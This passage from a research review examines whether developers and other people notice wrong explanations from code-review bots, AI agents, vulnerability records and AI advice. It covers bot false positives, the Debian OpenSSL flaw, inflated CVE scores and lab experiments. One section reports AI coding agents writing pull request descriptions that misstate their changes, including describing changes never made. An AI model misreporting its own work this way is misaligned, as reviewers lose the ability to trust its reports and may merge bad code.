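Umann and Porkoláb subtracted 2.5 from each rating and added up the results, so a positive score means a reader found the notes useful on balance. In one comparison, the mean score was −0.71 for one version of a report and 2.24 for another. Reports scored worse when the analyser misjudged, in either direction, whether a function was relevant to the bug.

Readers therefore react when an explanation points them to the wrong place, at least in small programs. But they were rating usefulness and weren't asked whether a note was wrong. The score also favours long reports. Ten notes rated 3 give a score of 5, while two notes with the top rating give only 3.

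### Replies to AI review bots

AI review bots write a new explanation for every finding. They comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before merging. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used bot, from 239 GitHub projects. Developers had replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%.

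The researchers sorted a sample of the replies by hand, and GPT-5.1 then classified the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, brought in colleagues to discuss 7.3%, and rejected 56.3%. They most often rejected a comment because the problem it reported did not exist. These false positives made up 43.3% of rejections, or 24% of all comments that received a reply.

The rate for all of CodeRabbit's comments could be quite different. Developers may be more likely to reply to a comment they disagree with than to one they act on. If every comment without a reply were sound, only 2.3% of all comments would be false positives. But developers surely ignored some bad comments too. The instructions for GPT-5.1 also favoured rejection, because a reply counted as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the suggestion or called in another person. Even a request for more evidence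 could count as a rejection.

In one of the false positives, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would load more results in an endless loop. The developer replied that the server determines whether there is another page to load, which prevents the loop. As in the audits, the explanation relied on a wrong assumption about something outside the code in question.

Lin and colleagues relied on the developers to judge which comments were wrong. That may overstate the bot's errors, because developers can be mistaken about their own code. The study also has no category for comments that flag a real problem but give the wrong reason. Such a comment counts as accepted if the developer works out the real cause, fixes it and replies "fixed".

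Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*) studied 54,713 comments by three AI coding agents in Python projects. They took a thread being marked as resolved as a sign that developers accepted the comment. Developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

These rates are much higher than CodeRabbit's 36.4%, but they don't show that the comments were better. Lin and colleagues counted only comments with a reply, while Cynthia and colleagues counted all comments. Developers may also resolve a thread after fixing the code, after deciding to ignore the comment, or just to tidy the page. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

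They also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 67, developers said the suggestion was incorrect. In 114, they had accepted the suggestion but not closed the thread. Some objections were very specific. For instance, when an agent warned about a possible problem with an input, the developer pointed out that the code already handled it four lines above. Ignoring a nearby check was also one of the most frequent failures in Lu and colleagues' audit, and this example shows that developers catch it at least some of the time.

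Less experienced contributors also caught errors, saying the suggestion was incorrect in 19% of their discussions, compared with 11% for each project's most active developers. Those developers more often defended the code as a deliberate design choice.

Cynthia and colleagues then tested which features of a comment predicted that developers would act on it. The strongest predictor was a ready-made code change, which a developer can apply directly on GitHub. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included one and 64.6% of the others. They were no more likely to act on a comment that included an explanation. They acted on 83.7% of the few comments without one, though most of those concerned simple matters such as documentation and naming. The clarity of the writing hardly mattered. Even using all the features together, the statistical model predicted poorly. Given one comment that developers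 acted on and one that they didn't, it would pick the one they acted on only 58% of the time.

A fix shows that someone acted on a tool's comment, but not that they read the explanation or believed it. A developer may apply the suggested change after checking only the code, or may believe the explanation but not act on it because the problem belongs in a different pull request.

### What developers say about checking

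Asking developers shows more directly what they thought of the explanations, though their answers depend on memory and honesty. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, had nine experienced developers use an in-house review tool for fifteen days. When asked what unsatisfactory reviews lacked, two of the nine said the reviews were factually incorrect, three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas, and four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code.

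In an earlier round, eight developers read the tool's reviews of ten Java methods and made ten negative remarks and six positive ones. Some of the negative remarks were about wrong variable types or input parameters in the reviews. The tool used small models from the Llama 2 generation, so it probably made more mistakes than current bots. Ramesh and colleagues didn't measure how often developers acted on its reviews or how many errors the developers missed.

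*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey covering more recent tools. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received 2,590 survey responses from others there in July and August 2026. When asked how they had responded to AI-generated comments on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 4% said they mostly ignored them.

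Respondents were choosing from a list of things they had done, so the 89% could include people who checked one comment in fifty as well as people who checked them all. Other answers suggest that thorough checking is difficult. Of the respondents, 35% said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 28% said that the feedback was hard or slow to verify that often. Nearly half (46%) worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

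One interviewee said that some AI comments "superficially" seem to make sense but don't, and that people then change the code and introduce problems. Newman and colleagues don't say how often this happens. This kind of error would look like a success in the studies of review bots, because the developer accepts the comment, changes the code and closes the thread.

Careful checking may be getting harder. Of the respondents, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than they did before AI tools wrote much of the code, and 13% felt it less often. Also, 23% said they had AI generate comments and post them automatically, so the author of a change is sometimes the first person to read them. Developers told Newman and colleagues about helpful remedies for most problems with AI review, such as giving the model project-specific instructions, but they had none for over-reliance.

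### Pull requests whose descriptions do not match the code

AI coding agents also open their own pull requests and write a description of each change. Reviewers can compare the description with the code, and can refuse to merge the change if they notice the description is false. Unlike a finding, the description doesn't report a fault.

Most descriptions match the code reasonably well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their changes. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared pull request descriptions with their commit messages and found a similarity of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. A similarity score mostly shows whether two texts are about the same thing, so a false statement about the right subject can still score well.

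Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for clear mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score combines three simple checks:

- whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed (30% of the score)
- whether the pull request changes the types of file that the description mentions, such as tests (40%)
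- whether the wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug (30%)

The researchers classed 406 pull requests (1.7%) as badly mismatched. In a sample of 600 that two of them had labelled by hand, about three-quarters of the pull requests with a low score were real mismatches, but the score missed nearly half of all the real mismatches. The score can detect a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed, but it would probably miss a subtle error like the one about `cache_remove`.

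Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues still found a significant association after controlling for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. The raw gap varies greatly between agents:

| Agent | Mismatched pull requests | Accepted if mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
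| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot accounts for most of the overall difference. When Gong and colleagues sorted mismatches by type, 74% of Copilot's were descriptions of changes it had not made. Some of these pull requests may have been empty or unfinished, and a maintainer would reject an empty pull request regardless of its description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to look for labels such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

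With Copilot's pull requests excluded, maintainers accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. This 20-point gap is some evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions. Another possible explanation is that agents describe their work badly when they have done it badly, and reviewers reject the bad code. Reviewers who noticed false statements might be expected to complain about them, but mismatched pull requests received fewer comments on average (0.37, compared with 0.64). Even if the description caused every rejection, reviewers still merged more than three in five mismatched pull requests.

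Reviewers don't seem to reward fuller explanations either. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. They classified 2,823 messages attached to the changes by whether each stated both what the agent had changed and why. Of the messages that stated both, 45.6% belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the others. Part of the difference comes from Codex, which wrote mostly incomplete messages but had a very high acceptance rate. For Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, the two rates differed by no more than about three points. Rabbi and colleagues did not measure whether the messages were true.

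Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on the code before and after each change. It reported at least one new weakness in 14% of the accepted pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones. Some of these may be false alarms. But if acceptance is so weakly related to the problems a scanner finds in the code, it probably isn't a sensitive measure of whether reviewers noticed a problem in the description.

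## Cases in which people acted on a wrong or misread explanation

For a few cases in which people acted on a tool's wrong or misread explanation, public records are detailed enough to trace who read what and what they did next. These cases can show how an error happens and how much harm it can do, but not how often it happens, because people only write up errors that somebody discovers.

### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

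Debian, a version of Linux, distributes its own copy of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting connections. In 2006 the Debian developer Kurt Roeckx removed two lines from that copy to stop a memory checker's warnings. One of the lines fed randomness into the generator that OpenSSL uses to make keys. Keys created on Debian, and on systems derived from it such as Ubuntu, became easy to guess. Debian disclosed the flaw, CVE-2008-0166, on 13 May 2008 in the advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), which dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006.

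The memory checker was Valgrind, which monitors a program as it runs. It warns when the program makes a decision based on uninitialised memory, which is memory the program has never set. Such memory contains whatever was there before, so relying on it is usually a bug. Valgrind's explanations for these warnings come from a template. In April 2006, Richard Kettlewell filed a bug report titled *valgrind-clean the RNG*, asking Debian to stop OpenSSL's random number generator from triggering them.

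The generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data and computes its output from the pool. The instruction `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)` mixes the contents of a buffer, `buf`, into the pool. It appeared twice in the same file:

| | Line 247 | Line 467 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the function | Adds data to the pool | Returns random bytes to the caller |
| What `buf` holds | Data supplied as a source of randomness | Whatever was in the caller's buffer before the function fills it |
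| Effect of removing the line | The pool loses almost all its randomness | Little or none |

Valgrind's warnings about both lines were correct. Line 467 reads a buffer that the caller has usually not initialised. Line 247 normally receives initialised data, but *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes how uninitialised bytes could reach it. One OpenSSL function requests 100 random bytes from the operating system and then adds the whole buffer to the pool, even if fewer bytes arrived. If only 60 arrive, line 247 mixes in those 60 along with 40 uninitialised bytes. Valgrind warns about the 40, which are harmless, but the generator needs the other 60.

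The warning showed that some of the data passing through line 247 was uninitialised. Removing the line made sense only if all of the data was uninitialised or the line had no other purpose, and the warning did not show either.

The location in the warning made the mistake easier to make. Valgrind reports the place where a program first acts on an uninitialised value, which can be far from where the value came from. Several callers triggered the warnings, and they all used the same mixing instruction. According to Cox, someone who reported the problem to Debian proposed a correct fix. The maintainer rejected it, reasoning that if other callers triggered the warning too, the fault must lie in the shared function.

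### What the reviewers saw

On 1 May 2006 Roeckx wrote to OpenSSL's development mailing list, quoting the two lines and saying that they added an uninitialised buffer to the pool. He thought the best option was to comment them out, but said he had no idea how this would affect the generator. He did not name the functions that contained the lines.

His description fits line 467 but is mostly wrong for line 247. So the people on the list were reviewing a mismatched explanation, though it was written by a person rather than a tool.

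Two people gave substantive replies. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, identifies the first as Ulf Möller, who wrote from an OpenSSL address. Möller thought the uninitialised data contributed little randomness and added, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." He also said Valgrind had produced thousands of bogus errors when he last checked. The second person had built OpenSSL with `PURIFY`, an existing setting that leaves out line 467, and then debugged a program without any warnings about OpenSSL. That setting might have solved Roeckx's problem without touching line 247. But this person also supported removing the uninitialised data, and neither reply mentioned what else passed through line 247.

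Cox suspects that the OpenSSL developers answered without looking at the code. He also conceded, after a reader suggested it, that Möller may have meant only that the lines could be removed from a debugging build. Edge thinks it was probably unclear to people on the mailing list that Roeckx was writing for Debian or planned to change its package.

The error was hard to see even for someone who knew it was there. Tim Hudson, who used to handle vulnerability responses for a line of security products, read the patch when Debian announced the flaw. Hudson (2008) says in *The actual change* that he missed the difference between the two lines on first reading. He saw it only when he looked at the whole file, because a patch shows little of the code around the changed lines.

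In *The perils of security tools*, Ben Laurie (2008), a member of the OpenSSL team, calls the case an example of "blindly fixing" problems that security tools report, and offers the rule "never fix a bug you don't understand". Following the rule would have prevented the flaw, but "blindly" is unfair to Roeckx, who said what he didn't know and asked the people most likely to know it. Laurie also says the team would have laughed at the change if Debian had submitted it as a patch, and Edge doubts that OpenSSL would have accepted it. Reviewers would probably have read a formal patch more closely than a question about two lines, which is also why Cox recommends proper code review over discussion by email.

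### How many keys were left

After line 247 was removed, the function that adds data to the pool mixed in the length of the data but not the data itself. It still raised OpenSSL's running estimate of how much randomness the pool held. OpenSSL returns an error when that estimate is too low, so the error that might have exposed the flaw never appeared.

The process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program, was the main thing that still varied. OpenSSL mixes it in so that copies of the same program don't produce identical output. Process IDs then ran from 1 to 32,767, so a program that made keys in the usual way could draw on only 32,767 streams of random numbers. The streams also depend on how a machine stores numbers, and Debian counts three kinds of affected machine, which makes 98,301 streams in all. A saved seed file could also change the result, but Roeckx (2008) explains in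 *bad debian openssl and -rand option* that its effect was predictable too.

For one type and size of key on one kind of machine, an attacker therefore had about 2<sup>15</sup> possibilities to try. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) estimates that generating every possible key pair took hours to days. An attacker could then find a server's private key by looking up its public key in the list of pairs.

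The process ID also helped hide the flaw. Without it, every Debian machine would have made the same key, and Cox thinks somebody would have noticed much sooner. Tests of the generator would probably have missed the problem, because the output of any single run still looked random. The pattern was visible only across keys from different runs.

### What the mistake cost

Installing a corrected OpenSSL did not repair the keys that the old one had made. Weimer advised users to recreate every key generated on an affected system. Even a good key was suspect if it was a DSA key, one of the common types, and anyone had used it on an affected machine. Edge (2008) reports in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that Debian reset all the passwords on its own machines and suspended key-based logins.

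Many administrators were slow to act. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day, starting four days after the disclosure, and found 751 with weak certificates. Almost six months later, 30% of the hosts that were vulnerable at the start remained so. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a site's identity, kept issuing certificates for weak keys long after the announcement.

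Some of the weak Debian keys lasted much longer. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, checked 355,055 of the public keys that domains use for signing email and found 855 weak Debian keys, which would let anyone forge signed messages from those domains. Böck's finding and explanation were correct, but the security team at Seznam, a Czech email provider, did not believe the report at first because they thought nobody could forge email with a key they weren't using. A forger can use a weak key as long as it is published, even if its owner doesn't sign with it.

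The total harm is unknown. Edge knew of no reported attacks at the time of the disclosure, but someone with a server's private key can often decrypt its traffic without leaving any sign.

Debian had removed lines 247 and 467 in response to the same warning. Removing line 247 was disastrous, and Debian later restored it. Line 467 stayed out, and in *Valgrind patch leftovers* (2013), Roeckx says there is nothing wrong with that part of the patch.

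### A critical score for a minor curl bug

A wrong explanation in a public vulnerability record can reach many more reviewers than one on a mailing list. The CVE catalogue, run by the organisation MITRE, gives each listed vulnerability a number and a description. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score out of 10, and many other sites and tools copy its entries.

In August 2023 an unknown person obtained a CVE record, CVE-2020-19909, for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. According to the record's one-sentence description, a crafted value for the retry delay could cause an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it. NVD gave the record a severity score of 9.8, or critical.

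The overflow was real. A user can tell curl how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer, and curl multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result is too large, it wraps round to a small number. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gives an example in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023). A user who asks for a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, gets a very short one. Stenberg puts it at 384 seconds, but a reader pointed out that it is 384 milliseconds:

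18,446,744,073,709,552 × 1,000 − 2<sup>64</sup> = 384

On Windows, which used smaller numbers for this calculation, a delay of about 25 days was enough to trigger the bug.

The record overstated the danger. The person running curl normally chooses the delay, so an attacker has no obvious way to exploit the overflow, and at worst curl retries too soon. Stenberg had already said so in July 2019, when a researcher reported it. The curl project treated it as an ordinary bug and released a fix that September. NVD's page linked to the fix.

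A severity score summarises claims about how an attack works. The 9.8 score implied that an attacker without an account could read data, alter it and shut the system down over the network. None of this came from an analysis of curl. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg quotes NVD's explanation that its policy is to assume the worst case when information is missing or unclear. That policy guards against underrating a real threat, but people who saw only the score could not tell whether it was based on analysis or assumption.

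After Stenberg complained, NVD changed five of the eight values behind the score. The new values described an attacker who already has access to the machine, can't read or alter any data, and can cause only a slight disruption. The score fell to 3.3. Stenberg noted that NVD justified the changes with links to Reddit discussions and did not refer to the code.

MITRE refused to withdraw the record, arguing that the overflow was a valid weakness and could cause a denial of service by making curl retry too often. But it marked the record as disputed, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous*. The amended description, reproduced in Launchpad's *CVE 2020-19909*, calls such a denial of service "not especially plausible", because the user would have to ask curl to wait weeks or longer.

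Some reviewers caught the error. Ubuntu, for example, marked its version of curl as not affected. But the correction depended on a maintainer who recognised the bug at once, had written the fix, and had a widely read blog. Nobody measured how much time other people spent on the record. In a comment under Stenberg's first post, a developer on another project recalled about 50 complaints in four years from users whose scanners had flagged the project's dependencies. The developer said none of the vulnerabilities could be exploited in the project.

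### A corrected description with the old score

The record for CVE-2023-42282, a flaw in the JavaScript package node-ip, listed the right function but the wrong consequence. The package handles internet addresses, and its `isPublic()` function checks whether an address belongs to the public internet. Older versions gave the wrong answer for some unusual spellings, such as `0x7f.1`, another way of writing 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.

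If a program relies on `isPublic()` to block requests to private machines, an attacker could submit an address in the unusual form and get the program to contact a machine that outsiders can't reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

The original description said that an attacker could use `isPublic()` to execute arbitrary code and obtain sensitive information. Mühlenhoff (2024) copied that text into a Debian bug report, *node-ip*, in February 2024, the day after the record's publication date. A developer who found no way to make an address run as code might dismiss the finding without checking the relevant point, which is whether the program uses `isPublic()` to decide which addresses are safe.

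The package's maintainer, Fedor Indutny, disputed the severity rating and made the project's GitHub repository read-only at the end of June 2024. He restored it a week later, after GitHub lowered the severity in its own advisory (Gooding, 2024, *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating*).

The description now says only that the package might allow server-side request forgery. NVD's *CVE-2023-42282 Detail* showed this new wording while NVD was reanalysing the record. But OSV's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the new wording with a score of 9.8. In May 2025, the security company Rapid7 added an entry, *Debian* (2024), to its database with the same wording and a severity of 10.

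Both scores imply that an attacker could take over the system, which fits the old description much better than the new one. A reviewer who read the text and the score together could spot the conflict without opening the code. A reviewer who sorted a long list of findings by score would put this one near the top because of a takeover risk that the record no longer describes.

### Cases that leave no record

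Debian's own records showed no sign of a mistake for two years. Kettlewell's bug report is marked as fixed on 14 May 2006, less than a month after he filed it. The change looked successful because the warnings had stopped.

At least one person saw the effects but could not explain them. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an administrator's account of setting up virtual servers for a marketing company in 2007. More than half of the servers running the new Debian release had the same key, and smaller groups shared other keys. The administrator tried to reproduce the problem, failed, replaced the duplicates and moved on.

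The attempts failed because the investigation changed the process ID. A script created each server's key soon after the machine started, always after the same number of programs had run, so the process ID was always the same. While investigating, the administrator ran extra commands or edited the script first, so each test server got a different process ID and a different key.

The administrator did not report the duplicates to Debian, and the flaw did not become public for several more months. Luciano Bello, whom Debian credits with the discovery, also found it by accident, when he generated many primes and got repeats. The administrator understood what the duplicate keys meant only after reading Debian's announcement.

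## Laboratory experiments with wrong, empty and persuasive explanations

In an experiment, researchers can keep an AI's answer the same and change only the explanation. If people then behave differently, the explanation is probably the reason. The experiments in this section used tasks such as identifying birds, reading X-rays and screening ideas for a competition. Researchers call the AI's answer its advice, which corresponds to a scanner's verdict. They measured how often people got the task right, how often they agreed with the AI, or how much they trusted or liked it. These measures can hint at whether people noticed a wrong explanation, but they don't show how often people did.

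### Wrong explanations for correct advice

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to correct AI advice that comes with a wrong explanation. In the study, 160 people in the United States classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They read a description of each style, then classified six buildings alone, twelve more in the main task, and a final six alone. In the main task, one group of 40 had no help. The other three groups saw the AI's answer, which was always correct, either by itself, with a correct explanation or with a wrong one.

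GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the wrong ones described features of a different style. For one Georgian house, the correct explanation mentioned the symmetrical front and evenly spaced sash windows, while the wrong one mentioned strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are more typical of Art Deco. Participants could check the explanations by reopening the style descriptions during the main task.

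| Help in the main task | First six buildings, alone | Main task | Last six buildings, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The group without help got 60.8% right in the main task and 51.3% on the last six buildings.

In the main task, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones (p = .021). They did only slightly worse than people with no explanation, and that difference could easily be due to chance. So people given a wrong explanation mostly just missed the benefit of a correct one.

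Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations left people less able to do the task by themselves afterwards, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the key comparison, the group with correct explanations scored 9.2 points higher on the last six buildings than the group with wrong explanations, but the p-value of .085 misses the usual threshold of .05. The group with correct explanations had also started 6.7 points ahead, before anyone had any help. It improved by 13.7 points between the first and last tests, and the group with wrong explanations improved by 11.2, a difference of about one extra building for every seven people. When Spitzer and colleagues compared the improvements directly, they found no significant difference between these two groups.

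The better evidence of lasting harm comes from a questionnaire in which participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = .046). Some of them had probably absorbed false descriptions from the explanations.

Nobody asked participants whether an explanation was wrong. The advice was always correct, so participants could only make a mistake by rejecting it, and those shown wrong explanations did so 14% of the time. This is under-reliance on the AI, although Spitzer and colleagues call it over-reliance. In the other 86% of cases, participants could have believed the explanation, ignored it, or seen that it was wrong and trusted the advice anyway.

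The questionnaire results are mixed on which of these was most common. People with wrong explanations trusted the AI almost as much as people with correct ones (47.1 and 48.8 out of 100). But they found the task more demanding, nearly as demanding as people with no help did. Perhaps some of them felt that the explanations didn't fit the buildings but didn't work out why.

Wrong explanations seem to have done more damage in an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solve 19 multiple-choice puzzles with a mock-up of ChatGPT. It answered 13 puzzles correctly, including the first nine, to build trust. For six of the 13, it gave an irrelevant reason. One puzzle asked for the odd one out in a list of words. The mock-up correctly chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the other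 words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

The students did significantly worse on these six puzzles than on the seven with right answers and correct explanations. A randomly chosen student's score on the seven would be higher than a randomly chosen student's score on the six about 79% of the time. The two sets contained different puzzles, but a separate study by the same team suggests that the six were easier, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. The drop seemed larger among weaker students, though this compares the top and bottom quarters of the class, about half a dozen people each.

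Students were about as confident in their answers with misleading explanations as with correct ones. Cabitza and colleagues take this to mean that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading. With 22 students and a p-value of .086, the data can't rule out a real drop in confidence. The interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy, because the misleading explanations supported the right answer. A student who believed the explanation would have chosen that answer, so students who got the puzzle wrong must have gone against the AI.

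Some students probably saw that the reason was bad and concluded that the answer was bad too. Cabitza and colleagues define their main result, the "XAI halo effect", similarly, as wrong explanations making users wary of correct advice. In the study by Hu, Wang and colleagues, developers also dismissed a real problem because of an inaccurate message.

### Expertise and the form of the explanation

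Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied whether the AI's advice was right as well as whether its explanation was right. Each of their 136 participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. The advice was right for six birds and wrong for six, and in each group three explanations were right and three were wrong. A six-bird quiz at the start divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

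Some participants read a sentence describing the bird. Others saw the three photographs the AI's image comparison had ranked as most similar. A sentence counted as wrong if any part of it didn't fit the species the AI had named. For example, a sentence with a white belly and a grey head as the reasons for "Cerulean Warbler" was wrong because that species doesn't have a grey head. A set of photographs counted as wrong if at least two of the three showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

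Two kinds of case show whether participants relied on the AI sensibly. They should switch answers when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong.

| Participants | Explanation | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Right photographs | 56% | 29% |
| Experts | Wrong photographs | 40% | 57% |
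| Non-experts | Right photographs | 91% | 4% |
| Non-experts | Wrong photographs | 65% | 6% |
| Non-experts | Right text | 89% | 5% |
| Non-experts | Wrong text | 86% | 0% |

Wrong photographs made non-experts much less willing to accept correct advice, while wrong text barely affected them. Three pictures of different-looking birds seem odd even to someone who can't name them, but a false sentence about a grey head reads like a true one.

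The result for text explanations is less certain than the table suggests. Non-experts' overall accuracy with text fell from 49% to 37% when the explanations were wrong, a larger drop than the small change in switching would suggest. Non-experts also named fewer than one bird in ten correctly on their own, so the figures for how often they kept a correct answer are based on few cases. For experts who read text, the differences between right and wrong explanations were less than ten points, and the paper's chart and prose give opposite directions for one of them.

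Experts with photographs kept a correct answer about twice as often when the photographs were wrong as when they were right. The photographs may have confirmed many of these experts' own answers, rather than alerting them to a bad explanation and leading them to discount the advice. Photographs counted as wrong if they didn't match the AI's answer, so when that answer was also wrong, they could show the correct species. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler and supported this with three photographs of Tennessee Warblers. According to Morrison and colleagues, the photographs were consistent with the bird on display in 60% of the cases where both the advice and the photographs were wrong.

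Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, from "might be" to "definitely". The tone had no measurable effect on whether people followed the advice.

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to professional review. In it, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. They had training in reading X-rays, but most were not radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one condition, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

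Each participant judged 20 images in each of four set-ups: the AI's suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the image areas that influenced the AI, and with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale of 1 to 7. Participants saw realistic mixtures of true and false statements rather than explanations made wrong on purpose.

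Two opposite effects left overall accuracy about the same in all four set-ups. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only written explanations were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both text and heat maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps. The text made participants more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and adding the heat map reduced this over-reliance.

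When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, the same readiness to agree helped. Participants with text alone were about 6 points more accurate than those in either set-up with a heat map. This may only mean that people overlooked mistakes in the text, even though it counts as a benefit of written explanations when only accuracy is scored. Overlooking such mistakes would be harmful in a task where the next step depends on the reason for the suggestion.

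Participants took about 43 seconds per image with a written explanation and 36 seconds without one, so they probably read the text. But they spent no longer on explanations with more errors, even though stopping to recheck a false statement would normally take extra time.

Users also preferred written explanations to heat maps. They rated the AI with heat maps as 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although both were equally accurate. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which kind of explanation will help them catch mistakes.

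A true explanation can mislead too. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was in the more correct half, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis. Reviewers therefore need to check whether its statements justify the verdict, as well as whether they are true.

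These are among many comparisons in the study, and several are only just statistically significant, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The contrast between text and images does fit the bird experiment, where a mismatch was easier to see in photographs than in prose.

### Empty explanations

Some explanations are not false but contain no information about the specific case. For example, a scanner's rule can have fixed text that warns that a function "may be unsafe" at every call. Psychologists call such explanations placebic because, like placebos, they have the form of the real thing but lack the relevant content.

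Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz introduced the idea of empty explanations in 1978. In their best-known test, a researcher asked to use a photocopier ahead of someone else and gave the empty reason that they had copies to make. As Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert recount in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), people complied much more often when a request came with a reason, and it mattered little whether the reason meant anything. Langer and colleagues attributed this to "mindlessness", a habit of complying whenever someone offers a reason. When complying had greater consequences, people paid attention, and a meaningful reason worked better than an empty one.

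The photocopier experiment was about favours between people, and nobody in it had to judge whether a claim was true. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in software, using a system that recommended healthy choices. According to a summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people trusted the recommendations more when they came with reasons, and empty reasons increased trust as much as real ones.

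Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people can tell empty explanations from informative ones. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which fictional individuals and couples should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test with ten more. After each practice answer, the computer showed the best ages. One group saw only these ages, a second also saw an empty explanation, and a third also saw an informative one.

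For a person who should wait until 70 to file, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that the person would live a long time, so the larger monthly payments from filing later would pay off. Both explanations are true, but only the informative one helps someone judge the next case.

| Group | Average error in the test |
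|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 years |
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years |

People given informative explanations did significantly better on the test than people given empty ones, who did no better than people given none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, and people's satisfaction was almost unrelated to their test performance.

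Participants had some sense of the explanations' quality. Those who did better in the test also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than having none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. Each explanation came after the correct answer, so participants had no advice to accept or reject. The experiment measured learning and satisfaction, and it can't show whether an empty explanation would persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

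Other research on that question is mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and one by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human rather than a machine.

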